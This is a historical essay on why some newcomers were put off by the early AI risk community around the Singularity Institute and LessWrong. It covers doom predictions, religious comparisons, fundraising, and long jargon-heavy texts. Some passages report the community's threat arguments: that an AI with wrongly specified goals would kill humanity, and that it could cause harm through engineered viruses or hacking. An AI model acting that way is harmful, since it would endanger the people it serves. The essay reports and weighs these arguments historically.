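# Why some newcomers were put off the early AI risk community

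## What the early AI risk community was and how newcomers met it

Between 2000 and 2013 a small group, talking mostly online, argued that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. They treated it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The group formed around a non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and from 2009 around a website, LessWrong. Many people who came across the group joined in, gave money or at least kept reading. Others, some of them well equipped to help, stayed away or took part for a while and left. Those who gave reasons complained of apocalyptic talk, long texts in a private vocabulary, disdain for academic credentials, contrarian habits and arrogance.

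### The Institute and its websites

The community's first lasting meeting place was a mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Its first email went out on 6 February 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its members argued about superintelligent AI, existential risk and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. On 27 July that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Institute stated on its tax form that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are safe for humanity. The founders thus started out wanting to build a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky concluded only in the next few years that a superintelligence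 would not necessarily follow human morality, and the warnings about AI grew from that conclusion.

The Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel became its main backer soon afterwards. It stayed small. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, interviewed its staff in February 2011 and published his notes. The staff put spending at around $500,000 a year and named four full-time employees, of whom Yudkowsky was the best paid, at about $80,000. A few visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got a stipend. The Institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

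An organisation worried about AI spent years publishing essays on how to think. *History of Less Wrong*, on the Alignment Forum (LessWrong's sister site for AI safety research), traces this to the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky often expressed annoyance at how other members reasoned. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then largely stopped posting to work on AI safety himself. After making less progress than he had hoped, he decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research needed, partly to find and train people who could do it.

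He did the teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. His several hundred linked essays, mostly from 2006 to 2009, became known as the Sequences. In February 2009 they became seed material for LessWrong, a community blog where any member could post and readers voted posts and comments up or down, giving each writer a score called karma. Some of the first users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's own *History of Less Wrong*. At its peak, LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day. Regulars treated the Sequences as required background.

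The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) reports that by the summer of 2011 LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than 25 places. The Institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which started at Stanford University in 2006 and drew about 1,000 people by 2011. The Summit made the community look respectable. Its speakers included Peter Norvig, Douglas Hofstadter and Stephen Wolfram, and national newspapers and magazines covered it. Karnofsky was not much impressed by these names. He told the staff that many impressive people had a loose connection with the Institute, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. The Institute held its last Summit in 2012, sold the conference, and in 2013 renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

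### The argument

Newcomers had to accept an argument that was short in outline. Machines surpass human ability in one field after another. Once they surpass people at designing AI, they can improve their own design, and the improved version can do so again, so intelligence far beyond the human level might arrive quickly. The community called this process an intelligence explosion, and it is one of the things people meant by "the Singularity". What the resulting machine does then depends on the goals its makers gave it. In the plan's opening letter, Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute, emphasized that such machines could bring unprecedented well-being if they had stable, beneficial goals. The argument also held that goals chosen without great care would probably be disastrous. The Institute's statement of its values suggests why its staff thought so. They believed that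 the most important problems require the "exactly correct answer out of a large space of apparently possible answers".

A reader can reject the argument at any of these points. Machines may not become good at designing AI, or each round of improvement may be slow enough to leave people years to correct mistakes, or decent goals may be easier to specify than the Institute feared. Members struggled to get anyone past all of these doubts in one conversation. They called the problem inferential distance, meaning the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must accept before a conclusion makes sense, and they responded by teaching the steps in order. Luke Muehlhauser defended this approach in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded in late 2011 just after he began running the organisation. He called the intelligence explosion a "mind-warping, emotionally dangerous, intellectually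 difficult" subject in which nobody could run a dozen experiments and learn from the failures. He thought people would have to reason correctly the first time, and so they needed training in reasoning. This meant that newcomers faced a long course of reading before they reached the argument itself.

Many people read LessWrong's material without accepting its conclusion about AI, or at least without putting AI first. In the site's second census, *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 180 of 1,090 respondents (16.5%) named unfriendly AI as the existential risk they feared most, while 194 named an engineered pandemic. Someone can fear a pandemic more and still take AI seriously, so the survey does not show how many were sceptics. But it does show that LessWrong did not consist only of people who had come for the AI argument and agreed with it.

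### Ways in, and what the Institute wanted

The same census gives the best figures for how people arrived. Of the 1,090 respondents, 302 had been around since Overcoming Bias, and 259 had followed a link from another blog. Another 196 came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction in which Yudkowsky taught his ideas about reasoning. A friend brought in 121, and a search engine 96. Only one person had heard of the site in a class, although 43% of respondents were students. Most people therefore met these ideas through strangers online or through a friend, without a teacher's authority behind them.

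These figures describe only the introductions that worked. If a talk at the Summit or an appeal for money put off most of the people who came across it, the census would not show that.

Some people came to notice the community through appeals for money. Supporters and potential supporters of the Institute asked GiveWell several times what a donation to it was worth. In the reply, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer began by admitting that all he knew of the subject came from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking with Vassar, a member of the Institute's staff. He was interested partly because so many people in the community thought analytically about how to do the most good. Other serious outsiders might have come in the same way, through a question about money, and judged the entire field by two blogs and a conversation with one staff member.

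The Institute wanted both attention and money from the people it reached. Its staff told Karnofsky that one broad category of their work was "evangelism", by which they meant getting more people interested and so preparing the ground for a future team that could build Friendly AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the software executive Edwin Evans offered to match every gift made up to 20 January 2011, to a limit of $125,000, according to *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, which carries the Institute's later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The fan fiction also raised money, contrary to Muehlhauser's expectations. He credited it with perhaps a quarter or a fifth of what the Institute raised in its matching drive of summer 2011.

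Above all, the Singularity Institute wanted researchers. It planned to look for them at universities, programming contests and the Mathematical Olympiad, and to recruit supporters through LessWrong. Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers had been thought through but not yet written up. He asked brilliant mathematicians and computer scientists who wanted "a shot at saving the world" to email him. If someone gave the Institute $100 million, he said, he would probably spend it on arguing the case in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and on hiring any he could persuade.

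Getting involved required much more of some newcomers than of others, so being put off meant different things for each. A casual reader only had to find the essays interesting, while a donor had to trust the organisation. A mathematician with a career had to believe that the problem was real, that they could work on some part of it, and that colleagues would not laugh at them. The same boastful sentence might amuse the reader, worry the donor and drive the mathematician away.

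### Who left a record

The main difficulty in this subject is that someone who reads two paragraphs, decides that the author is a crank and closes the page does not usually write an essay about it. The surviving testimony comes from critics who published, members who complained, and members who announced that they were leaving, all of whom cared enough to write. A good deal of it is on LessWrong, which the people of most interest here had decided not to visit again.

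In 2011 the site had 100,000 monthly visitors, but that year's census drew only about one respondent for every hundred of them. The census author could confirm from their karma that 519 of the respondents had ever posted. Not all of the other 99% were put off by the site. Many must have arrived from a search engine to read one essay, and others read happily for years without posting. An unknown number disliked what they saw, but the visitor counts cannot separate them from the rest.

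A selection effect distorts evidence when only some kinds of people join a group, stay in it or leave a record. One commenter under *2011 Survey Results* combined 822 respondents' karma, the share of the Sequences they had read and their time in the community into a single measure of attachment. The more attached people were, the more likely they were to name unfriendly AI as the greatest risk. The Sequences may have persuaded them, but the same pattern would appear if the Sequences persuaded no one and the unconvinced drifted away. We can't tell which happened from a survey of people present at one moment.

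Among those who did write, it helps to distinguish people who rejected the argument from people who accepted much of it but disliked or distrusted the community, and from people who joined and later left.

A comment under LessWrong's *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* lists four informed dissenters: Karnofsky, the mathematical physicist John Baez, Katja Grace and Robin Hanson. The commenter wrote that all four were highly educated, had read the Sequences, and still disagreed with the Institute. This is good evidence against the idea that critics had merely failed to do the reading, but it is weak evidence about whether the community's manners put newcomers off. Hanson disagreed with the Institute's conclusions, but he had been one of the two principal writers of Overcoming Bias, so neither the length of the essays nor the people had driven him away. It is also possible that someone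 irritated by the tone would give an objection to the argument instead, because it sounds more serious.

People who accepted the argument about AI risk but still held back are more useful witnesses, because disagreement about AI cannot fully explain their reluctance. Karnofsky told the Institute's staff in 2011 that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including the view that unfriendly AI is an existential risk, but that he was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and the approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could check, such as patents, publications or commercial products, and he offered to keep watching for them. He showed distrust but little distaste, and a better record might have won him over. He also appears on the commenter's list of people who disagreed with the Institute. Such lists should be read with caution, because they can group people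 who doubted the organisation, as he did, with people who rejected the danger.

A clearer case of distaste comes from a comment under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post from 2010, the year complaints of arrogance became public. The commenter, a relative newcomer, thought the community should have easily won over someone like him. Its writings had convinced him that technological risks deserved far more attention, but he kept running into "red flags". Still, he had read a large part of the Sequences and stayed to comment, whereas less patient people would have felt the same things sooner and left.

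Former members know the community from the inside and can often say what made them leave. Roko, for example, was a well-known contributor who left LessWrong in 2010 after a quarrel there. But people who read the essays, learned the vocabulary and stayed for a year or two can mainly describe what made staying unpleasant, and their accounts are weak evidence of what stops others from joining. Some departures also involved no stated complaint. Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellows programme, resigned in 2011 for a business opportunity, and Vassar gave up his salary in the same year to start a medical company, according to Muehlhauser. Treating every departure as a reaction to the culture would include both men without evidence.

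We know about the people who were put off and said nothing almost only from others' accounts. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, by a graduate student in pure mathematics, reported that most of the smart people he had met who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible, and that this had made them less inclined to think about existential risk. If he was right, these were the recruits the Institute was losing. However, he gave no number, and he inferred their reason himself. In February 2014 he added a note saying that his picture of the Institute had been somewhat unrepresentative when he wrote. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than they had seemed to him.

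These accounts are not enough to estimate what share of able newcomers the community lost because of its tone. That would require knowing how many newcomers met that tone, how many of those would otherwise have joined, and how many of them stayed away because of it, and nobody collected these numbers. The accounts can establish that a given reason influenced a particular person. When several people who did not know each other give the same reason, it was probably not peculiar to one of them. There is still no way to tell from the accounts which reason drove away the most people.

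Public complaints may also miss some reasons altogether. Muehlhauser himself almost didn't join the Institute. While living in Los Angeles, he assumed he was not special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, and he applied only because Louie Helm, an Institute volunteer, called him on Skype and persuaded him. Nine months after that first contact, he was running the Institute. Without the call, he would have been another reader who never got in touch, and anyone who inferred his reasons from the public complaints would have been wrong.

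## Predictions of extinction and the religious comparison, 1999 to 2011

Talk of extinction began before the Singularity Institute existed. At first the feared threat was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, and AI was the proposed solution. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last revised at about twenty, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Laboratories could already position single atoms and turn any DNA sequence into a protein, so he thought little was missing except the right design. Once the technology arrived, he thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and considered deliberate misuse virtually certain. He saw only two stable outcomes, which were that people would create a superintelligence or wipe themselves out.

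Yudkowsky was just as blunt on a transhumanist mailing list. In *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), his candidates for the "most probable kill" were "grey goo" (runaway machines that consume everything to copy themselves) and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology. Another member, Billy Brown, teased him about his pessimism. That March he made estimates, which den Otter (1999) quoted and disputed in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, which he saw as the rescue, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

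In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for completing a "seed AI", one that starts out less intelligent than people and improves its own design, though he preferred 2005. He said these were deadlines for finishing before nanotechnology arrived, not the most likely dates. A hasty reader would have taken them as another dated prophecy.

The predicted nanotechnology had not arrived by 2010. Garfinkel lists the forecast among several examples, which he calls cherry-picked, of Yudkowsky expressing dramatic views with too much confidence. Another is a 2001 prediction that the Institute's small team would have an AI beyond human level by 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. One defender replied that citing these predictions was like digging up somebody's high-school essays, and that Yudkowsky had long ago disavowed his opinions from those years. Garfinkel answered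 that people don't usually found an organisation on a high-school essay and devote years of work to it.

Garfinkel has the stronger case in that exchange, but readers in 1999 could not know how the forecast would turn out. They saw someone very sure of himself predicting a total catastrophe within a short time. AI already had a bad reputation for over-confident predictions. Andrew Lias warned that over-confident dates for AI had made many outsiders treat the whole venture as a joke, whatever the merits of particular research, and Leitl (2000) endorsed his message as "very true" in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*.

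### Doom and rescue in one message

Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that sudden exposure to all of his ideas would probably send some readers "screaming into the night, maybe literally". He therefore proposed to introduce them in layers. Newspaper articles and introductory pages would mention AI and nanotechnology but leave out the godlike machines, and interested readers would follow links to stronger material. He ruled out lies in the introductory layer so that someone who went on to read everything would not feel deceived by the first page. But he saw no point in toning down the advanced pages, even if hostile readers might find them. He expected at least 1,000 readers for every one who would help, so the plan could work even if most readers were indifferent and some were horrified.

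The same document also uses the language of salvation. Yudkowsky wanted writers to make people feel "the holiness of creating a new mind unmarred by hate". He wrote of evangelists, of a "Silicon Crusade" to convert Silicon Valley, and of "Apotheosis", or becoming a god. He thought writers should present the exciting prospects before discussing the risks at length, because readers attached to the goal would accept more danger to reach it. He conceded that this could be seen as leading people down the garden path, but thought it would be unethical to use their attachment to persuade them that there were no risks. Three years later, in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he asked whether eternal life would be boring.

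The religious comparison came easily, because this small group expected the world to end within a few years unless a being of unimaginable power arrived first and abolished death. Insiders used religious images against each other too. Den Otter, who took superintelligence seriously, preferred no Singularity to being at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and he argued for delay until he could become one. In his column *Open the Future* (2004), Jamais Cascio complained that some enthusiasts treated opponents of a singularity as people trying to deny them Heaven. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her* (2010) wished the movement had fewer "self-styled geeks salivating at immortality and terminator arms".

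That commenter meant the Singularity as a general idea, and may never have heard of the Institute. People often confused the two. To most people the Singularity meant the books of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who charted the rise of technological progress and expected it to lead to immortality. The science journalist John Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

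### Aaronson, Szabo and the timetable

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had been reading Overcoming Bias for two years when he explained, in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about the Singularity. His main target was Kurzweil's date of about 2045, but his reasons also applied to the Singularity Institute. He shared the community's values. He would have abolished death after about five seconds' hesitation, and he thought that machines with enough wit and originality would deserve rights.

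His first reason came from his own field, where people can often state a problem perfectly without knowing how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody must answer first, and he saw plenty of those to answer before his contemporaries could reach human-level AI. He also thought that people approaching such a distant goal might discover it had been the wrong one. A few capable people were already thinking about the subject, so there was less need for him to do so. The Doomsday Argument, according to which our place among all the humans who will ever live suggests that few may come after us, had made him wary of glorious futures. Finally, he had done some AI programming himself, including work on a team of football-playing robots, and he guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia".

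Aaronson's five reasons are objections to the argument, or to working on it himself, and they would still have applied if the community had used the plainest vocabulary. He did write of the "Singulatarian religion" and the "Rapture of the Nerds", a joke on the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the world ends. But in the same passage he called the idea compatible with the laws of physics and worth answering. His case is therefore weak evidence that religious overtones drove able people away.

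Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He argued that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away, or impossible, when they were five years away. This is a good answer to "centuries or millennia", but it counts equally against a plan with a deadline of 2005. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, responded to Aaronson's remark that he hadn't chosen to spend his life on the Singularity by writing, "You still have time to change!" He was presumably joking, but a street preacher could have used the same words.

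Nick Szabo, a computer scientist with several friends in the movement, usually avoided arguing with them about their disagreements, but in 2011 he set out his objections. He argued that every growth curve that looks exponential eventually flattens, because physics limits how much information a system can process. He also argued that learning programs got good only at things a computer could simulate accurately, which ruled out most of the world. Finally, he argued that a general intelligence would lose in the market to machines built for one task each, because the economy rewards specialisation.

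Some of his readers had a strong reply to the first point. They argued that the physical limits are so far above present computers that growth could continue through many more doublings before it flattened, and that a plateau far above human ability would be enough to cause trouble. The point about specialisation is harder to answer this way because it doesn't depend on limits. One commenter responded to it by arguing that a machine able to do whatever an average person can do through a computer would transform the economy, whether or not anyone called it general.

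Szabo also objected to the tone, though at much less length. He called the Singularity incoherent and, "as the capitalization suggests, basically a religious idea", and said it was a handy way to sell AI research to investors. The capital letter is weak evidence, since historians also capitalise the Renaissance. One of his readers replied that rejecting the Singularity without compelling evidence was religious too, and another begged everyone to leave theology out of the discussion.

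### The two-month silence

Shortly before LessWrong opened in 2009, Yudkowsky announced a ban on discussing Friendly AI or any other Singularity topic during the site's first two months. He admitted that he had lately written too much about these topics on Overcoming Bias, and apologised to readers who had no interest in them. He wanted the new site to have a general audience, and feared that it would otherwise become too narrow and disappear.

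He considered another reason more important. He wrote that some subjects tend to drive people crazy even when there is truth behind them. His standard example was quantum mechanics, and he also included AI. Friendly AI also seemed to make people less enthusiastic about the dull work that had to come first. Someone who might happily hand out leaflets promoting better reasoning would find that trivial compared with building a mind that saves the world. He had spent years trying to launch a Singularity movement directly, and it "just wasn't getting traction". He still hoped to recruit some of the people who came because they were interested in better reasoning.

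So the ban was only partly about appearances, and it may itself have looked awkward. Yudkowsky was open about his "ulterior motives" in the announcement, but newcomers who began with the essays on reasoning may not have read it. In autumn 2010, LessWrong members were still arguing over what the site was for. One insisted that everything there revolved around the danger from AI, though this was "not obvious". Another pointed to the site's subtitle, which mentioned only the art of human rationality. A reader who spent months on that art and then found a campaign about extinction risk behind it could reasonably have felt recruited.

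### Goertzel and the missing argument

The 2010 quarrel began with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as a former director of research at the Institute. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) agreed that AGI carried significant risks and might even threaten human existence. But he rejected the much stronger claim that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably end the human race.

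Goertzel complained that he could not find the argument for this claim, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. As far as he could see, a community that prided itself on rationality had not laid out its central claim in clear steps. He asked for a link and promised to revise his essay if such an argument existed. Meanwhile, he built his own version, in which an AGI without a proven design would probably undergo a "hard takeoff", a fast intelligence explosion. The resulting superhuman mind would probably come from the vast majority of possible minds whose goals do not fit complicated, fragile human values, and it would have no reason to keep people around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises.

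One LessWrong member replied by directing doubters to the papers on the Institute's website. Another wrote that Goertzel had got a step wrong, because the worry was less that roughly human values would drift after being built in, and more that programmers would underestimate their complexity and never build them in properly. A third compared AI to governments and corporations that already pursue the wrong goals and that nobody manages to stop. Someone asked for this comparison to be written up, "ideally, as a piece of SIAI literature".

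The correction about values is fair, but it rather supports Goertzel's complaint, because a critic who has to assemble the argument himself will be told that he assembled it wrongly. Hanson had the same trouble earlier. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might advance, he called one of his posts "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky called one of his own "What I Think, If Not Why" (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, a page of material for a proposed article, lists twelve of Yudkowsky's posts and eight other pieces by him.

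One of those eight was a full-length paper on AI as a global risk, which Yudkowsky had recommended to Aaronson in 2008, so a written case already existed. The Institute lacked a short one with its premises in order. Salamon (2011), a member of the Institute's staff, started on this in an extended abstract that drew on human evolution, where fairly small changes in the brain had led to a great leap in ability. The Institute's side eventually conceded the point when Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote, in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, that nobody had yet published a brief, systematic review of the issues. They offered theirs to fill the gap. Goertzel resumed the dispute with Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012).

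Goertzel's objection to tone differed from Szabo's. He thought the Institute sounded far more certain than anything it had written would justify, and he would have made the same complaint about an over-confident engineer.

### The appeal for money

The missing argument mattered most when the Institute asked for donations. One of the angriest contributors to the LessWrong discussion, a donor, wanted to see probabilities, references to outside research and a list of the main premises, so that anyone who saw the warning and the appeal could judge them together. The donor wrote that the evidence so far did not justify giving people nightmares and asking for most of their money. If a stranger announced that a particle collider had a 75% chance of destroying the world, any sensible person would ask what independent physicists thought, and would not be satisfied with "do you have better data than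 me?"

Another member replied that Yudkowsky was hardly unique in asking for money. Medical charities also describe something terrible and then ask for a donation, but their donors can check that the disease exists and that the hospital treats it. The Institute's donors had to rely largely on the people who would receive the money to tell them that the danger was real and that the Institute could reduce it. The prospect of extinction also distorts donors' judgement of how much to give, because if the whole future is at stake, even a small chance of helping seems to justify almost any gift. A preacher who announces the last days can make the same argument.

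Money had been part of the message from early on. Another contributor to the 1999 thread *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* wrote that the movement had less money than time and brains, so being a Singularitarian was for now "about money". Yudkowsky estimated in his plan that getting started would cost around $100,000, and he planned to raise most of the later funding from Silicon Valley millionaires. This shows why doubts about the argument turned so quickly into doubts about the organisation, though none of it is evidence of bad faith and the Institute's modest salaries do not suggest a racket. In December 2010, two months after Goertzel's essay, someone posted a link to the LessWrong discussion of the essay under the announcement of the Tallinn-Evans matching drive.

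### What the religious comparison explains

The community's defence was that someone who sees a real danger has to describe it as one. If Yudkowsky believed in 1999 that humanity had a 30% chance, a soothing tone would have been dishonest. He also made the practical point that you can't expect your audience to take your work seriously if you don't. In 2010 a LessWrong member mocked the idea that he should censor his thoughts in case they gave people nightmares.

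This is a sound defence of alarming statements, but it doesn't address how confidently people make them. Although Garfinkel thinks AI risk deserves extremely serious attention, he complains that Yudkowsky, in his public writing in the early 2010s, treated arguments with important gaps as nearly decisive. He also worries that excessive estimates of doom make the community look "irrational, cultish", and so put off people who could work on the problem.

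The comparison with religion explains that reaction well. Most people have heard of preachers who named a date for the end of the world and, when it passed, named another. Someone who meets a new group that sets a deadline, promises eternal life and asks for donations will recognise the pattern within a minute, long before hearing any argument about self-improving software. Dismissing the group at that point saves time and is usually right. Scientists who dismiss it also avoid embarrassment in front of their colleagues.

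The comparison is less accurate as a description of what the Institute's staff believed. They expected the catastrophe to have ordinary physical causes and thought engineers could prevent it. Yudkowsky also went from believing that a superintelligence would be safe to believing that it would be dangerous by default, and most churches would not have kept a member who reversed such a central belief.

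The resemblance to religion can't settle whether a machine that redesigns itself would quickly surpass people. That depends on facts about computers and intelligence. The failures of earlier prophets do give an outsider reason not to take such a warning on trust, but their record is a little misleading, because nobody would have survived to report that a prediction of extinction had come true.

How people reacted to such predictions also depended heavily on who made them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had heard talk of sentient robots before and had considered it science fiction. Joy (2000) recalled in *Wired* magazine that he was taken aback to hear Kurzweil, whom he respected and whose inventions he knew, make a strong case that such robots were a near-term possibility.

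## The length and vocabulary of the founding texts, 2001 to 2010

Joy listened because he already respected Kurzweil. Few newcomers had a similar reason to trust Yudkowsky, so they had to judge the argument by his large body of writing.

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on a paper about designing an AI to write what he called "a small subpaper" on making one safe. He announced a draft the following April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The draft was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the rest of the paper. He assured readers that "The answer to your question IS here" and asked them to check a list of frequently asked questions before sending comments.

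*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had grown to 820 kilobytes by June. Yudkowsky described it as "near-book-length" and advised anyone who needed a solid knowledge of the subject to read it straight through. At six characters a word, 820 kilobytes is about 137,000 words, which would take between seven and eight hours to read at 300 words a minute, though some of the file may have been formatting. People in a hurry could read shorter articles on the Institute's website. Yudkowsky also provided a 46-page glossary, which he thought readers might enjoy browsing "as a break from straight reading". It has entries for "e.g." and "kilo" as well as "shaper/anchor semantics", so he seems not to have known who his readers would be.

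Yudkowsky used the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis" for an AI because he thought "it" could refer to anything else in the paragraph, while "he" or "she" would encourage people to imagine a human being. He knew this annoyed readers and apologised twice. He had borrowed the pronouns from a novel by Greg Egan, whom he admired. According to a commenter under *What To Do*, a LessWrong post from 2011, Egan's later novel *Zendegi* mocked characters modelled on Yudkowsky and his blog.

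Yudkowsky explained that the document was so long because he wanted to cover the cases where something went wrong. "Any damn fool can design a system that will work if nothing goes wrong," he wrote. That is a good reason to write a long design document, but a poor reason to give it to beginners.

Some well-qualified readers admired *Creating Friendly AI*. Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but complained nine years later that he could not find the Institute's central argument. These views are consistent, because *Creating Friendly AI* is mostly about how to design a safe AI and has much less on why an AI without such a design would probably kill everyone.

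### Fifty hours of essays

After LessWrong opened, regulars sent newcomers mainly to the Sequences. According to EA Forum's *LessWrong*, these essays were meant to be read in a specific order. The individual essays were short. GreaterWrong, another site that displays LessWrong's posts, lists reading times of three or four minutes for several in its October 2007 archive.

But there were hundreds of essays. One member, who was writing a program to process them, counted 702 posts and 917,854 words, leaving out the threads of quotations and stopping at a post from April 2009. At 300 words a minute, the speed LessWrong assumes in its estimates of reading time, those posts take 51 hours to read, or just over ten weeks for someone who reads for an hour on five evenings a week. That speed is rather fast for arguments about probability and quantum mechanics. At 200 words a minute, the same reader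 would need 76 hours, or about fifteen weeks.

Another member calculated that the Sequences were 1.16 times as long as the King James Bible. The member pointed out that even Christians seldom read the Bible from cover to cover, though they believe it explains how to live forever. The Sequences were easier to read and had a more bookish audience, but few people would start something that long because a friend recommended it.

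The essays also linked to one another heavily, so it was hard to read just a few. One newcomer wanted to read only the series on quantum physics, but after several days of preliminaries and many earlier articles, he had not quite reached it. People complained of a "tab explosion" because they opened several more essays from each one they read.

One defence of the Sequences' length was that they summarised a larger literature. When a sceptic objected that a text of about 4,000 printed pages was not a summary, someone replied that the published research on biases alone was longer. That is true, but nobody asks newcomers to read all that research before joining a discussion.

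### New words and old ideas

The vocabulary was a separate obstacle. Some terms in *Creating Friendly AI* and Yudkowsky's later writing stood for ideas that had no established name, while others renamed ideas that academics had discussed for decades.

| Term | In plain English | Existing academic name |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom tournament | A test of whether an AI still makes good moral decisions when its makers feed it false information or shut down half its mind | None for moral decisions, though engineers call the general method fault injection |
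| External reference semantics | A design in which the AI treats its written goals as an imperfect description of what it should want, so that it can correct them | None established |
| Supergoal | Something wanted for its own sake | Final or intrinsic end (philosophy) |
| Subgoal stomp | A means to an end gets in the way of the end, as when you take the bottom block from a tower to finish the top | Goal displacement (sociology, about organisations) |
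| Making beliefs pay rent | Holding only beliefs that tell you what to expect to observe | Close to testability (philosophy of science) |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer | Close to ideal-advisor theories (ethics) |

New ideas need names, and readers learned a new idea when they learned what a "wisdom tournament" was. New names for existing ideas were harder on specialists. A philosopher who met "supergoal" had to work out that it meant something familiar, then check whether Yudkowsky had changed the idea slightly or simply not read the earlier work. The new name also hid objections already made under the old one, and it could look like an attempt to take credit. Beginners noticed none of this, so a student could think a page was original when a professor thought it showed ignorance of the field.

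Yudkowsky knew how to connect his vocabulary to that of specialists. When the mathematician John Baez interviewed him in the autumn of 2010 and asked about ethics, he listed "google keywords" that moral philosophers might recognise, including "reflective equilibrium", their term for adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree. He admitted that an old essay of his on the subject offered no such keywords. The list took only a few paragraphs, and a similar one at the start of each sequence would have saved specialists much of the work of translating his terms into their own.

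Much of LessWrong's vocabulary was standard academic language, and Yudkowsky often used it with its usual meaning. "Newcomb's problem", for example, is a puzzle from philosophy about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. Terms like this confused general readers but not specialists.

People who stayed came to find the vocabulary useful and even enjoyable. One member said he had gained few new beliefs from the Sequences but had learned the community's jargon from them. He once watched a friend explain an interpretation of quantum mechanics by waving his hands, and could follow because he remembered the diagrams the friend was trying to draw in the air, though anyone else in the room would presumably have been lost.

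### Inferential distance

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, an October 2007 essay that takes about three minutes to read, Yudkowsky argued that short arguments fail because people underestimate inferential distance, the number of steps a listener is missing.

He began with prehistory, when people evolved in bands of at most 200, without writing, and everyone had the same background knowledge. If you found a new oasis, you had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. You would hardly ever have to explain two new concepts at once. Anyone who said something with no obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot, because he could not have learned it from a body of knowledge that no one else had heard of.

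Yudkowsky thought that people still expect a short explanation to be enough, even though some conclusions now lie a hundred steps from common knowledge. In his example, a biologist defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned to value simplicity from the history of science. Someone without that training finds the remark mildly interesting and wonders why the biologist is so excited. The biologist decides that the listener is stupid, and the listener decides that the biologist is arrogant. Yudkowsky wrote that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. His remedy was to start from what the audience already accepts and supply every step.

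The evolutionary explanation is a guess, and the essay offers no test of it. But the advice doesn't depend on it, because psychologists had already described the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know, and teachers see it too.

A long chain of steps is also a reason for doubt. If an argument has ten steps, and a careful reader thinks each is 90% likely to be right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Yudkowsky told Baez something similar, that one error could send a chain of reasoning to "Outer Mongolia", and gave this as a reason for writing the Sequences. He hoped that "something like a month's worth of reading at least" would protect people against the usual mistakes. But a reader who finishes the reading and finds every step merely plausible should still be unsure of the conclusion.

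Some members replied that the case for AI risk did not depend on a single chain of claims. A superhuman machine could do terrible harm by engineering viruses, building tiny machines or breaking into computer systems, so the argument survives if any one of these turns out to be impossible. This helps answer what such a machine could do, but not whether anyone will build one soon or what it would want.

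### "Read the Sequences"

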